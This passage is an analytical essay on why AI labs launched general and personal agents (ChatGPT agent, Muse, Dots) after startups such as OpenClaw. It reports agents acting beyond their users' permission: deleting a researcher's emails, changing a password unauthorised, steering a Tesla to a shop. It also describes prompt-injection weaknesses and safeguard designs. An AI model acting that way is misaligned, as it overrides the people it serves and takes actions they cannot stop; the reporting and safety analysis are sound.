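OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT agent in July 2025 showed how much unreliability the company would tolerate. Landymore's *OpenAI’s New AI Agent Takes One Hour to Order Food* reports that Isa Fulford, the project's research lead, admitted the agent had taken almost an hour to order some cupcakes. Fulford still found this easier than doing it personally. In OpenAI's launch video, the agent planned a tour of American baseball stadiums and put one stop in the Gulf of Mexico.

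Many customers tried the agent and stopped using it. According to The Information, four million paying subscribers used it each week at its peak, around the time of launch, or about 11% of the 35 million people who used a paid version of ChatGPT each week. Within a few months, fewer than one million were using the agent each week.

OpenAI's goal was for 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users, then 680 million people, to use the agent. At its peak, 0.6% did. The comparison is a little unfair because most of those users didn't pay and couldn't use the agent at launch. The fall among paying users is more informative, although many new features lose users once the novelty has worn off.

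A person with knowledge of the project told The Information that people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose browser agent. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* adds that some didn't know it existed and that problems with speed, reliability and security contributed to the decline. These causes are hard to separate, because a subscriber who waits an hour for the agent to order cupcakes is unlikely to keep experimenting until they find a task it does well.

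OpenAI turned to specialised agents such as Shopping Research, which recommends products. The Decoder reports that these are easier to understand and more reliable, because the team has fewer features to fit in. This again suggests that a narrow agent could have worked before a general one did.

The fall in usage suggests that OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent too early. If OpenAI had been waiting for a model good enough to keep customers, it would have waited past July 2025. The agent may have had to reach a minimum level of reliability before launch, but that minimum was low.

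### Startups had the same models

Unreliable models were just as much of a problem for startups, which launched anyway. MultiOn released its browser extension 15 months before GPT-4 scored 12% on OSWorld, and the models available at the extension's release were probably weaker.

One possible answer is that startups got more out of the models, because the software around a model can make a large difference. In Yutori's list, OpenAI's o3 completed 23.0% of the tasks by itself and 56.0% inside an agent built by the startup Simular. Outsiders were already doing this kind of work when the labs entered the field. *Agent S* (2024), which came out in the same month that Anthropic launched computer use, describes an agent built on GPT-4o and a Claude model and its tests on OSWorld.

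Other developers had also reached Operator's level on simple web tasks. On WebVoyager, a benchmark of browsing on live websites, OpenAI's new model scored 87%. *Computer Use Gains Momentum* reports the same score for an agent from the startup Kura, and 83.5% for Google's Mariner. On the harder WebArena, OpenAI's model scored 58.1%, compared with 57.1% for the best existing web agent.

But the labs could have built such software themselves, and its benefits can be narrow. In the Apple test, OpenClaw came with ready-made recipes for common chores. Claude in OpenClaw completed 89.4% of the tasks that matched a recipe, while a plain screenshot agent completed 55.9%. Help Net Security reports that OpenClaw had no advantage on tasks without a recipe, and with most models it did worse than the plain agent.

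Independent testing also makes it unlikely that startups launched first because their agents were dependable. Hamel Husain, Isaac Flath and Johno Whitaker of the research company Answer.AI tested Devin for a month after it went on general sale. In *Thoughts on a Month with Devin* (2025), they reported three successes, 14 failures and three inconclusive results from 20 tasks. The version Cognition had shown early users nine months before was presumably no better.

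Manus had similar trouble. Kyle Wiggers of TechCrunch, in *Manus probably isn't China's second 'DeepSeek moment'* (2025), asked it to order a fried chicken sandwich. It crashed on the first attempt, and on the second it found a suitable sandwich but couldn't complete the order. One reviewer's request and one team's 20 tasks are too few to establish a failure rate, but both products reached customers while they still failed often at ordinary requests.

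Weak models therefore explain why nobody could buy a reliable agent in 2023 or 2024, but not why startups offered unreliable ones while the labs offered none.

### Do large companies need a higher standard?

Perhaps a company with hundreds of millions of users needs a more reliable agent than a startup with a few thousand early adopters. If 1% of ChatGPT's 680 million weekly users each gave an agent one task a week, and one task in 200 ended in an error that was hard to undo, there would be 34,000 such errors a week. At the same error rate, a startup with 10,000 users, each giving its agent one task a week, would have 50.

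The risk to each user is the same, but the lab would have far more complaints to handle and more reputation to lose. Many of its customers also wouldn't realise they were trying something experimental, whereas early adopters of a startup's agent usually know this, and some enjoy finding where it breaks.

This is a good argument against giving everyone an unreliable agent, but a lab can limit who gets it. OpenAI offered Operator only to Americans on a $200 plan, Google gave Mariner to trusted testers, and Anthropic offered computer use to developers. A similarly limited preview in 2023 would not necessarily have exposed more people than MultiOn's did. A lab might still have feared being blamed for its agent's mistakes, but making the model more reliable is only one way to reduce that risk.

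The argument fits the launches of late 2024 and early 2025 quite well. Anthropic, whose consumer business was much smaller than OpenAI's, released an agent it called "slow and often error-prone". The agent couldn't yet drag or zoom, and it could miss a notification that appeared between two screenshots. During recording of the launch demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a screen recording and lost all the footage. In another session it left a coding task and began looking at photos of Yellowstone National Park. OpenAI launched three months later with a considerably better model, and Google, which had the largest audience of the three, limited its agent to testers.

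By October 2025, OpenAI had become more willing than Anthropic to release an unfinished agent. It gave Atlas's agent to paying subscribers around the world, while Anthropic still limited its browser extension to a small pilot. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.9% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 47.3% for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI didn't release until December. ChatGPT still had by far the larger audience, so the number of users can't explain the reversal.

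## Were the labs putting their people and computing power into other products?

In December 2025, six weeks after OpenAI launched Atlas, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to delay work on agents and improve ChatGPT instead. This is the most direct evidence that a lab postponed agents to work on another product. His instruction came too late to explain the timing of the browser agents of 2024 and 2025, but it is relevant to the personal agents of 2026.

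### Why an agent costs more to serve than a chatbot

A chatbot usually answers a question with one call to the model. An agent makes a call for every step, and each call normally includes the whole history of the task, because the model keeps nothing between calls. Labs measure this work in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

If each step adds 1,000 tokens of instructions, web pages and results, the model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second, and so on.

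| Steps in the task | Total tokens read |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 55,000 |
| 50 | 1,275,000 |
| 100 | 5,050,000 |

Doubling the length of a task roughly quadruples how much the model has to read. Labs can store what the model has already read, which makes processing it again cheaper. But even if re-read tokens cost a tenth as much as new ones, the 50-step task would cost more than 170 times as much as the single step.

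In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how many tokens agents use by giving eight models 500 real software problems, four times each. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code, mostly because they kept re-reading their context. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, cites a benchmark whose realistic tasks took an average of one million tokens and 90 tool calls.

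Willison quotes much lower ratios from Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). In Anthropic's data, agents typically used about four times as many tokens as chats, and groups of agents working together used about 15 times as many. The tasks probably explain the gap, since repairing a large program takes far more steps than most requests. Booking a restaurant table presumably falls somewhere in between.

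The cost of running an agent is also hard to plan for. When a model in the coding study attempted the same problem more than once, its highest token count was typically about twice its lowest, and in extreme cases 30 times as high. Models also used more tokens on problems that all of them failed than on problems that all of them solved, so an unreliable agent is also expensive to run.

### How a lab chooses among products

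A lab has a limited supply of chips at any time, so it has to decide which products are worth the most for the computing power they use. Suppose the same chips could answer 1,000 questions or complete ten agent tasks. A subscriber on a flat monthly plan pays the same either way, so the lab gains from running the agent only if doing so attracts or keeps subscribers. A startup that buys access to the model by the token, however, pays the lab for every task.

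Labs were already spending computing power on startups' agents, which weakens the case that they were saving it for other products. But the startups paid for what they used, so a lab could sensibly sell tokens to Cognition while hesitating to put its own agent into a $20 plan.

OpenAI's pricing fits this reasoning. It first offered Operator only on its $200 plan, and the agent it launched in July 2026 uses up more of a customer's allowance on complex tasks. The $200 price would also be consistent with limiting the number of users for safety reasons.

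OpenAI was short of computing power just before Operator's launch. Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025), in *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race*, recall that in December 2024 the company complained that it was struggling to keep up with demand for ChatGPT. It was also announcing new products daily in a 12-day series, including its o1 reasoning model. Either could have made January a convenient month to launch Operator, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

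### The code red memo

Altman sent the memo on 1 December 2025. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), the memo called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and asked staff to delay other work, including autonomous agents and advertising. Newsday, relaying the Wall Street Journal's account, listed the delayed agents as ones for health and shopping, along with a personal assistant called Pulse. The memo gave priority to ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation.

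These accounts are based on a leaked memo, but OpenAI later confirmed the policy. Fidji Simo, then its chief executive of applications, told reporters that the code red was a way to "define things that can be deprioritized".

Kahn and colleagues write that OpenAI postponed advertising, online shopping and, "to a lesser extent", agents. They also report that the code red was to last eight weeks. OpenAI launched Dots, its personal agent, 43 weeks after the memo. Even if all work on personal agents had stopped for the full eight weeks, the pause would account for less than a fifth of that time.

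The threat from Google's Gemini 3, a general model that powered a rival chatbot, prompted the memo. This response to competition slowed OpenAI's agents down, which is the opposite of what the reaction explanation predicts.

### A smaller forecast for agents

OpenAI already expected less from agents by then. The Information reported that the company halved its forecast for 2025 agent revenue to $1.4 billion. OpenAI made the cut a few months after launching ChatGPT agent in July, as customers were abandoning the product.

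A company that has just halved its revenue forecast for a product gives up less by postponing it. But in this case, the product was a low priority partly because it had been poorly received, and its unreliability had contributed to that.

The forecast also gives little reason to think OpenAI had neglected agents earlier in the year. The company had launched three in ten months and hoped to earn billions from them. Evidence that other priorities kept OpenAI from selling a browser agent in 2023 or 2024 would have to come from those years, but the memo and the forecast both date from late 2025 or after.

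### Sora and Brockman's ranking

OpenAI's choices in autumn 2025 are better evidence of its priorities than its memos. That September, as ChatGPT agent was losing users, the company released an app for its Sora video generator and hoped to build a social network around it. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora consumed significant computing power. OpenAI was therefore willing to use scarce chips for entertainment when it could have used them for agents.

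OpenAI reversed that choice on 24 March 2026, when it announced that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reports that Simo had told employees a week earlier to pause all "side quests" and focus on coding and business users. Altman said that OpenAI needed to "concentrate our compute and our product capacity" on automated researchers and companies, according to Business Today's *“I felt terrible…,” said OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on killing Sora* (2026).

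Closing Sora was less of a sacrifice than it looked. Downloads had fallen 45% by January, and the app had drawn complaints about deepfakes and copyright. The closure ended a planned billion-dollar investment by Disney, but no money had changed hands. Sora's researchers kept working on simulating the physical world, now for robotics, rather than moving to agents, so the closure mainly freed chips.

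That spring, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company's top two priorities were now a personal assistant that knows the user and their goals, and an AI that can solve hard problems. He said OpenAI would not have enough computing power even for those two.

Brockman also gave a technical reason for dropping Sora: its models were on a different "branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models behind ChatGPT, so improving one did little for the other. OpenAI kept image generation, which is built on GPT. By this reasoning, a product's priority depends partly on how much of its research other products can use. That favours agents, because they run on the company's main models.

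Low priority is a poor explanation for any delay after spring 2026, because Brockman's ranking put a personal assistant among OpenAI's top two projects by then. Customers did not get Dots until the end of September. A shortage of computing power could have held it back despite its priority.

### From Codex to ChatGPT Work

If other priorities delayed a lab's agent, its launch should follow a reorganisation, as happened at OpenAI. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that Brockman had formally taken charge of product strategy and was consolidating teams for an "agentic future". Thibault Sottiaux, who had led the coding agent Codex, took over the central product team. On 9 July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent that can spend hours on a project and produce documents, spreadsheets and presentations.

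ChatGPT Work, which resembles Anthropic's earlier Claude Cowork, is built on Codex. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) says more than five million people were using Codex each week, over a million of them for work outside software development. OpenAI had tried the same approach with businesses in April, when *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) presented shared agents for teams, also powered by Codex.

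A coding agent is useful for office work because it can already read files, run commands, check the results and try again. If a user wants 200 invoices turned into a spreadsheet, it can write a short program, whereas a browser agent might have to click through them one at a time. In Big Technology's *OpenAI's Plans For Its New ChatGPT Superapp*, Andrew Ambrosino, who leads the Codex and ChatGPT app, says that code underlies both the programmers' version and the simpler one. Switching between them changes the user's experience but not the agent's abilities.

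The project didn't need many people. *Meet the OpenAI Engineer Leading ChatGPT’s Biggest Transformation Yet* reports that it gained resources as OpenAI closed other initiatives, but that the Codex team had only about 40 people two months before. OpenAI had 3,200 employees in December 2025, so this was a little over 1% of its staff. OpenAI could have found 40 engineers for a general agent earlier if it had wanted one badly enough, though perhaps not 40 with the same experience of building agents.

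### Did coding agents hold back consumer agents?

Anthropic put coding first more consistently than OpenAI did. Axios describes a "tight focus" on coding tools that won over developers, followed by agents for other office work. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s new ‘super app’ boss hopes to persuade users*, cites spending data from the payments company Ramp in which 34.4% of American businesses were paying for Anthropic's products in May 2026 and 32.3% for OpenAI's. Anthropic led for the first time, largely because of Claude Code.

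Success with businesses probably reduced Anthropic's interest in consumer agents. The company had a much smaller consumer audience than OpenAI or Meta. According to September 2026 figures in Computertrends, a Czech technology magazine, the Claude app had 200,000 downloads, while ChatGPT had 3.1 million and Meta's new Muse had more than 2.5 million. Anthropic would have reached fewer people than OpenAI with an always-on agent for household errands, and the agent would have competed for chips with services that programmers were already paying for.

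But coding also gave Anthropic, and later OpenAI, a way into general agents, as both turned a coding product into one for other office work. Research on a coding agent also benefits the consumer agent, unlike research on Sora. Coding and consumer agents therefore compete mostly for the chips that serve customers.

The evidence about Google is more indirect. It announced Mariner, Jules and Deep Research on the same day in December 2024, so coding did not obviously come before consumer agents. Google may have been more distracted earlier. Kahn and colleagues recount that it declared its own code red after ChatGPT appeared, merged its two AI divisions in 2023 and spent much of that year catching up with OpenAI's models. Google would have struggled to offer a competitive agent without a competitive model, so the need to catch up may have delayed its agents even if nobody had made them a low priority.

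### Sottiaux's account of the timing

Sottiaux, who now runs OpenAI's main products, gives a different reason for the failure of its earlier agents. He told Nolan in June 2026 that Operator "was early" and "didn't quite work" because the models weren't ready. OpenAI often had to confine Operator to a restricted environment because the agent made mistakes when it had more freedom to handle transactions. Sottiaux said that newer models could use many more tools, understand vague instructions and follow users' intentions closely enough to be given wider permissions.

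This is evidence that the models were immature, from someone with good reason to know. It is also a convenient explanation, because blaming old models makes the earlier failures look like bad timing rather than bad decisions, and Sottiaux was promoting a new agent as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. Sottiaux had previously led Codex, not Operator, and so had little to lose by criticising Operator.

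If the models weren't ready, OpenAI launched both Operator and ChatGPT agent too soon. Sottiaux's account fits the wait for ChatGPT Work better. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work on the same day as GPT-5.6, the model that powers it. The reorganisation and the better model therefore arrived close together, and it's hard to say which one OpenAI had been waiting for.

### Regional law

A lab might also delay an agent because of laws on privacy, competition or AI. The personal agents of September 2026 partly support this. Computertrends reports that Dots was unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and that Muse worked only in the United States and Canada.

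The magazine doesn't say which law, if any, was responsible. Switzerland and the United Kingdom are outside the European Union, so EU law alone doesn't explain OpenAI's list, though both countries have data-protection laws similar to the EU's. Muse was also unavailable in most of the rest of the world, which suggests Meta had reasons besides European regulation, such as limited computing power or a lack of local partners.

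OpenAI's other launches weaken the legal explanation. It released Atlas worldwide on macOS, and in July 2026 it made the desktop app with ChatGPT Work available globally. That app can run scheduled tasks, connect to email and calendars, and operate the user's computer, which covers much of what a personal agent does. If those functions were legal in Europe in July, it's unclear what the law prohibited in September, unless the difference was that each Dot works continuously on its own computer.

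Regional law explains where a lab launches better than it explains when. A company worried about European rules can launch first in America, as OpenAI did with Operator and Dots. The law would delay the first launch only if the company insisted on launching everywhere at once, and none of these companies did.

### Websites that refuse agents

An agent that shops or makes bookings also needs websites to give it access. Amazon blocked Muse from shopping on its site, citing security and customer experience. Amazon may also have had commercial motives, since it is exploring its own AI devices.

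Meta reduced its dependence on such decisions by making agreements. Computertrends lists integrations with Walmart, Best Buy, Sephora and several other retailers, along with Expedia for travel, OpenTable for restaurants and the full catalogue of the shopping platform Shopify. Negotiating with so many companies takes time, so it could delay a lab that wants its agent to work well on the first day. A startup with a few thousand users might send its agent to the websites without agreements and see which companies objected.

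This would be a difference between labs and startups, but the only evidence for it is that Meta had partners soon after launch. OpenAI launched Operator without the cooperation of most of the websites the agent visited. In March 2026, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's shopping strategy from handling purchases to helping people browse products, which Axios treats as part of a wider retreat from consumer projects. Trouble with retailers, weak demand or the cost of computing power might have contributed to that change.

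### Is a priority just a judgement about the other causes?

The priorities explanation may only restate the other three, because a lab ranks its products by how well they work, what could go wrong and what its rivals are doing. Altman described roughly this process in Telecom Live's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman breaks silence on shutting down Sora*, saying that OpenAI has a few times stopped other projects when it realised that something important was working or about to work, as it did with GPT-3. On that account, agents became a higher priority in 2026 because the models had improved.

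Caution and computing power can also be hard to separate. In an interview hours after OpenAI introduced Dots, Sottiaux said that the company devotes a very high share of its computing power to safety systems, according to 董's *“重置之神”Tibo*. If every agent needs extra models to check its actions, stricter safeguards leave fewer chips to serve customers. A company that says it lacks the computing power to launch an agent may mean that it lacks enough to launch one safely.

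The objection is right about the halved revenue forecast, which mostly reflected an agent that customers didn't want, but it is less convincing about the code red. Altman postponed work on agents on 1 December because Google had improved a different product and OpenAI was moving people to defend ChatGPT. That decision didn't require any change in the agents' safety or reliability. With twice as many engineers and chips, OpenAI might have defended ChatGPT without postponing the agents, which distinguishes a shortage of resources from the other causes.

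Low priority can explain a delay of at most about three and a half months in OpenAI's personal agent, from the December memo to Simo's instruction in mid-March. A shortage of computing power may have added to that, as Brockman's account implies. But in July OpenAI offered ChatGPT Work in its desktop app on every plan, including the free one, which it is unlikely to have done without chips to spare for agents.

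## Were the labs reacting to startups and to each other?

Meta launched Muse in September 2026, within weeks of a 14-person startup's personal agent becoming popular, and OpenAI launched Dots three weeks after Muse. Nobody builds an always-on agent that quickly, so these rivals can at most have changed when Muse and Dots came out. However, an earlier rival appears to have given Meta the idea.

### From OpenClaw to Dots

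The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger built OpenClaw in November 2025 while playing with AI coding tools to organise his life. Users download it, connect it to an existing AI model and give it instructions through a messaging app. According to an AFP interview published by Dawn, Steinberger had used it to check in for a flight to Tokyo. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called OpenClaw "the next ChatGPT".

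Users in China adopted it especially quickly, and the country's cybersecurity authorities and IT ministry warned about its risks. In February 2026, an agent belonging to Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, began deleting her emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer "like I was defusing a bomb", according to The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent*.

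OpenAI hired Steinberger the same month, and Sam Altman said Steinberger would "drive the next generation of personal agents". Steinberger wrote on his site, steipete.me, that he had spent the previous week talking with the major labs. OpenClaw would move to a foundation and stay open source, and OpenAI was already sponsoring it.

The hire shows that OpenAI took OpenClaw's success seriously, but not that OpenClaw changed the company's plans. Altman had told staff on 1 December to delay work on agents. The pause was planned to last eight weeks, so it was due to end in late January regardless of OpenClaw.

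When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work in July, Anthropic already offered Claude Cowork, which works with a user's files and connected applications and can run on a schedule. Big Technology asked Andrew Ambrosino, who leads the ChatGPT app, how OpenAI would compete with a company that had launched earlier. "Going first has its weaknesses sometimes," Ambrosino replied, adding that OpenAI had now seen how such a product should work.

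According to Shivam's *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark*, Google's Gemini Spark can collect travel bookings from a user's emails into a spreadsheet and keeps working when the user's device is off. On 11 August xAI, now SpaceXAI, began testing Grok Bot, a group of agents that log in to applications and use them as a person would. Soha's *OpenAI dots ra mắt 2026 giúp ChatGPT tự động làm việc* (2026), a Vietnamese report, gives that date.

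Instinct, the 14-person startup, let people text its agent through iMessage or WhatsApp. It admitted only people invited by a friend or picked from a waitlist. Hindustan Times reported in October that Instinct's user numbers were still growing by about 10% a day, which doubles them roughly every week.

Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September and made it free for most uses. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated 2.8 million downloads in the first two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*. It estimated more than 10 million in a little over a month, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI announced Dots on 29 September for customers on its more expensive plans.

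### Why Meta launched in September

The best evidence that any lab launched an agent in reaction to a startup concerns Meta's Muse. The Indian Express reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, met in August with Alexandr Wang, who leads its AI work, and Nat Friedman, who leads its AI products, to discuss Instinct. Meta had been delaying Muse over safety concerns, but three people with knowledge of the meeting said Zuckerberg feared losing a competitive edge and declared Muse ready despite the risks. Two of them said Wang and Friedman knew of worrying results from recent tests, including one in which Muse changed a user's password without permission.

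Meta disputes that pressure from Instinct led to the launch. Its spokesperson said the company had "even delayed shipping Muse for several months to make sure we got this right". Both sides agree that Meta delayed Muse for safety, and disagree only about why the delay ended. The delay is fairly credible, because people who think Meta launched too soon have little reason to invent it.

Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, told The Indian Express that the company had a version it could have released by April. He told Reuters that the extra security work allowed Muse to "hit the minimum bar we needed to". If Shah is right about the April version, Meta held back a usable product for about five months while xAI and Instinct got ahead of it. Meta probably would not have accepted that delay if it had no safety concerns.

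The other explanations probably account for some of the five months. When employees tested Muse, it sometimes disobeyed commands or led people to buy from fraudulent websites, failures of reliability as well as safety. The model was also changing. Early versions of Muse ran on Anthropic's models, and Meta introduced its own, Muse Spark, only in April. Meta released an improved version of Muse Spark on 2 September, six days before the launch. Wang said the update would help pave the way for personal agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026).

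It's unclear how much sooner Muse came out because of Instinct, since nobody has reported the date Meta would otherwise have chosen. *Meta Plans Personalized Agentic AI Assistants for Users* cites a report by The Information that Meta wanted to finish internal testing by the end of June. On that schedule, Muse was due at about the time Instinct became popular. The August meeting shortened Muse's testing by a few weeks if Meta would otherwise have launched in October, or by several months if it would have waited for the encrypted version it has promised for later in the year.

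Meta's caution therefore seems to have been real and to have lasted until waiting put the company at a disadvantage to a competitor. Anthropic also released its first chatbot only after a rival had launched, but it had been waiting to avoid starting a race. Meta had been waiting because its agent took actions users hadn't authorised, and Instinct's success didn't fix that problem.

### The argument from development time

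Meta's experience gives a rough idea of how long a lab needs to build a personal agent. OpenClaw appeared in November 2025, Friedman demonstrated Muse to the board in February, and Meta had a releasable version by April. That is about five months for a company that had committed itself fully. Shah said "there was no hedging," and Friedman had ordered 200 Mac Minis, the small computers on which many people ran OpenClaw, and stacked them outside his office for employees to take.

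The table compares that estimate with the time between each earlier event and the launch it might have caused.

| Earlier event | Lab's launch | Time between | Enough time to build the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, November 2025 | Muse | About 10 months | Yes |
| OpenAI hires Steinberger, February 2026 | Dots | About 7 months | Yes |
| Instinct's rise, August 2026 | Muse | Less than 6 weeks | No |
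| Grok Bot's first tests, 11 August 2026 | Muse | 28 days | No |
| Muse, 8 September 2026 | Dots | 21 days | No |

Meta's five months is only one example, and OpenAI might have been faster because it already had many of the parts. In July 2025 it had released an agent that worked on "its own computer" (*Introducing ChatGPT agent*, 2025). AESOP Academy (2026) describes an April 2026 update that let Codex operate a Mac, remember things between sessions, and wake up to continue a job over several days. On 27 August, Gizmodo's *Nevertheless, OpenAI Persists With New Always-On Agent* reported Wired's finding that Codex's public files contained code for a "Persistent mode".

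OpenAI was therefore building an always-on agent at least 12 days before Muse came out, so Muse can't be the reason it built Dots. OpenClaw could be. Of those three pieces of work, only the July 2025 agent is older than OpenClaw, and it carried out tasks on request rather than running all the time.

OpenClaw clearly influenced Meta's project. The ambition came first, as Zuckerberg had published a memo about "personal superintelligence" in July 2025. But Shah said the team "couldn't quite point to what exactly that product was going to be", and that "it all kind of clicked" after OpenClaw took off among developers. Paul describes Muse as modelled on OpenClaw.

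Development times also help show whether the agents of 2025 were reactions to startups. OpenAI might just have had time to build ChatGPT agent as a response in the four months after Manus launched, but it had released Operator before Manus. Anthropic had likewise released computer use before Comet. In both cases the startup could have affected the launch date or some features, but the lab had begun the underlying work earlier.

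### Learning from a rival and fearing one

A rival's success can show a lab what kind of agent people want, or make it afraid that someone else will win those people. OpenClaw did the first for Meta, and Instinct's growth did the second. Both count as reaction, but they have different implications for the delay. If a lab hadn't thought of a product until it saw a rival's, it hadn't been holding that product back, out of caution or for any other reason.

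Startups would often launch new kinds of agent before labs even if both were equally quick, because there are more startups. If 95 small developers and five labs each had the same chance of being first to build a successful new kind of agent, a small developer would be first 95% of the time. The real numbers are unknown, and labs have advantages in models and money, but there are far more startups and hobbyists than frontier labs. Most of their experiments fail and are forgotten, which makes the labs look slower than they were.

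Meta had a memo and a newly restructured AI division, but no definite product. The prediction that a reacting lab shows "little sign of a launch" before a rival succeeds is therefore too simple.

### Was Dots an answer to Muse?

Reporters quickly connected Dots to Muse. The Indian Express wrote that people saw Dots as OpenAI's response to Muse, and that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had mistakenly called Dots "Muse" in an interview. Each Dot has a cartoon avatar, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) says OpenAI borrowed Muse's bubbly style. Dots also stumbled a few times during live demonstrations on stage.

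None of this is strong evidence. The slip of the tongue shows that Friar had Muse in mind, but everyone in the industry probably did that month. Designers can draw a new mascot in three weeks. The failed demonstrations may reflect haste, but agents were unreliable enough to fail in well-prepared demonstrations too. Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer had more success in limited testing. Newton's Dot drafted an email to a lawyer and helped fill in an insurance broker's document by finding the lease and researching city websites. Newton called it highly capable, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026).

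Even without Muse, OpenAI's developer conference and new model were also good reasons to launch Dots in late September. OpenAI introduced Dots at the annual conference, and companies normally plan such events months ahead. It had released GPT-6 Astra, the model behind Dots, earlier that month. Muse might still have persuaded OpenAI to present a product that it would otherwise have kept for later.

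OpenAI also aimed Dots at different customers. It sold Dots to professionals and businesses, while Muse is a free consumer app that Zuckerberg plans to fund partly with a cut of the purchases it makes. Adam Crisafulli of the advisory firm Vital Knowledge thought this was "probably a relief for Meta", as quoted in CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Altman told reporters to expect a mass-market product "someday". If OpenAI had built Dots to stop Muse, it would more likely have offered something free to ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

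Dots looks more like the next step in a business that was already growing fast. Codex had about five million weekly users in June, and Codex and ChatGPT Work together had more than 35 million by the end of September, according to *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push* in Business Standard. OpenAI has since moved closer to Meta's market. By December it was bringing Dots to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan, according to *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* in Tom's Guide.

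Rivalry between labs can still decide the day of a launch. OpenAI announced its April update to Codex hours after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. AESOP Academy attributes this to the labs' growing habit of releasing products on the same day to take attention from each other. OpenAI must have built the update before that day, whatever its reason for announcing it then.

### Could OpenClaw have come from a big company?

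Steinberger told AFP that OpenClaw "couldn't have come from those big companies" because they "would have worried too much about what could go wrong". If he is right, caution held the labs back until OpenClaw's success overcame it.

Steinberger has some reason to tell the story this way. It makes his own project look bold. He was also working for OpenAI by the time of the interview, and saying that the labs worried too much about harm reflects well on his employer. He met with the labs after OpenClaw had taken off, so he hadn't seen them decide against building something like it. But he had talked to several of them and seen unreleased research, which makes him better informed than most outsiders.

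The claim that caution held the labs back doesn't fit OpenAI's behaviour very well. In October 2025, a month before OpenClaw, OpenAI released Atlas, whose agent worked in the user's own logged-in browser, and warned that its safeguards wouldn't stop every attack. So the company wasn't too worried to let an agent near people's email. Shah's account doesn't fit the claim either, because Meta's team had been unsure what to build rather than afraid to build it.

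Steinberger is more convincing about the original OpenClaw, a free program that anyone could modify and connect to almost anything. Friedman said that when he discussed sleep with his OpenClaw agent, it took over his self-driving Tesla and sent him to a grocery store for magnesium pills. Few large companies would have released a product that could do this without warning. A lone programmer has much less money and reputation to lose, and people who install experimental software on their own computers expect some trouble.

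Steinberger also deliberately kept OpenClaw hard to install so that people would stop and learn what prompt injection is, and he worried about the businesses that had sprung up to make installation easier. As a safeguard, difficult installation wouldn't suit a large company like Meta, which wanted Muse to work for billions of people with no technical experience.

In his post about joining OpenAI, Steinberger said he wanted to build an agent "that even my mum can use", and that this would need "a lot more thought on how to do it safely". So the labs probably wouldn't have released OpenClaw as it was. But that doesn't mean they had a safer version ready and were too afraid to launch it.

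### The safeguards in Muse and Dots

The table shows the main protections that each company described at launch.

| | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent works | A separate virtual machine in Meta's cloud for each user | A separate cloud computer for each Dot; users can also connect their own |
| Check on its actions | A second agent, Sentinel | A separate check before the Dot acts |
| Needs the user's approval | Sensitive actions such as sending email and buying things | Changing passwords, permanently deleting data, and whatever the user's rules specify |
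| Unprompted background work | Can continue tasks, but asks before sensitive steps | Read-only |
| Passwords | Hidden from the agent | Hidden from the model |
| First users | Anyone in the United States | Adults on certain paid plans |

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) explains that Sentinel runs on the same machine as Muse, but the system keeps the two apart. If Muse wants to email a buyer about a used car, it proposes the message, and Sentinel can allow it, block it or ask the user. Nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. An attacker who fools Muse therefore still has to get the action past Sentinel, much as in Google's design for its Chrome agent.

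Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta's executives knew users might approve everything by reflex if Muse asked too often. They let Muse continue low-risk tasks the user had already authorised, and required approval for sensitive ones.

When a Dot has no assigned task, it does "proactive research", looking through connected apps for ways to help. In Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, one tester's Dot noticed a forgotten invoice, prepared it, and sent it after getting approval. OpenAI's most distinctive restriction is that the Dot's tools can only read during this research, so it can't send messages, change anything in an app, or control the browser or computer. A malicious email it reads during this research can't make it forward the user's bank statements, but might still lead it to suggest something harmful later, which the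 user would have to notice.

Both companies launched with known weaknesses. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* said the model, like many others, was susceptible to prompt injection when acting as an agent. Hindustan Times reported in October that some security researchers thought Muse was still susceptible. OpenAI tested whether Dots would stay within their permissions when those permissions changed during a series of tasks. Mint's *OpenAI's Dots can act on your behalf* reports that the tests found some moderately serious violations, but no severe breaches or data theft. Testers who simulated attacks also found that Dots needed to improve at handling sensitive information and asking for confirmation.

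### What went wrong with Muse

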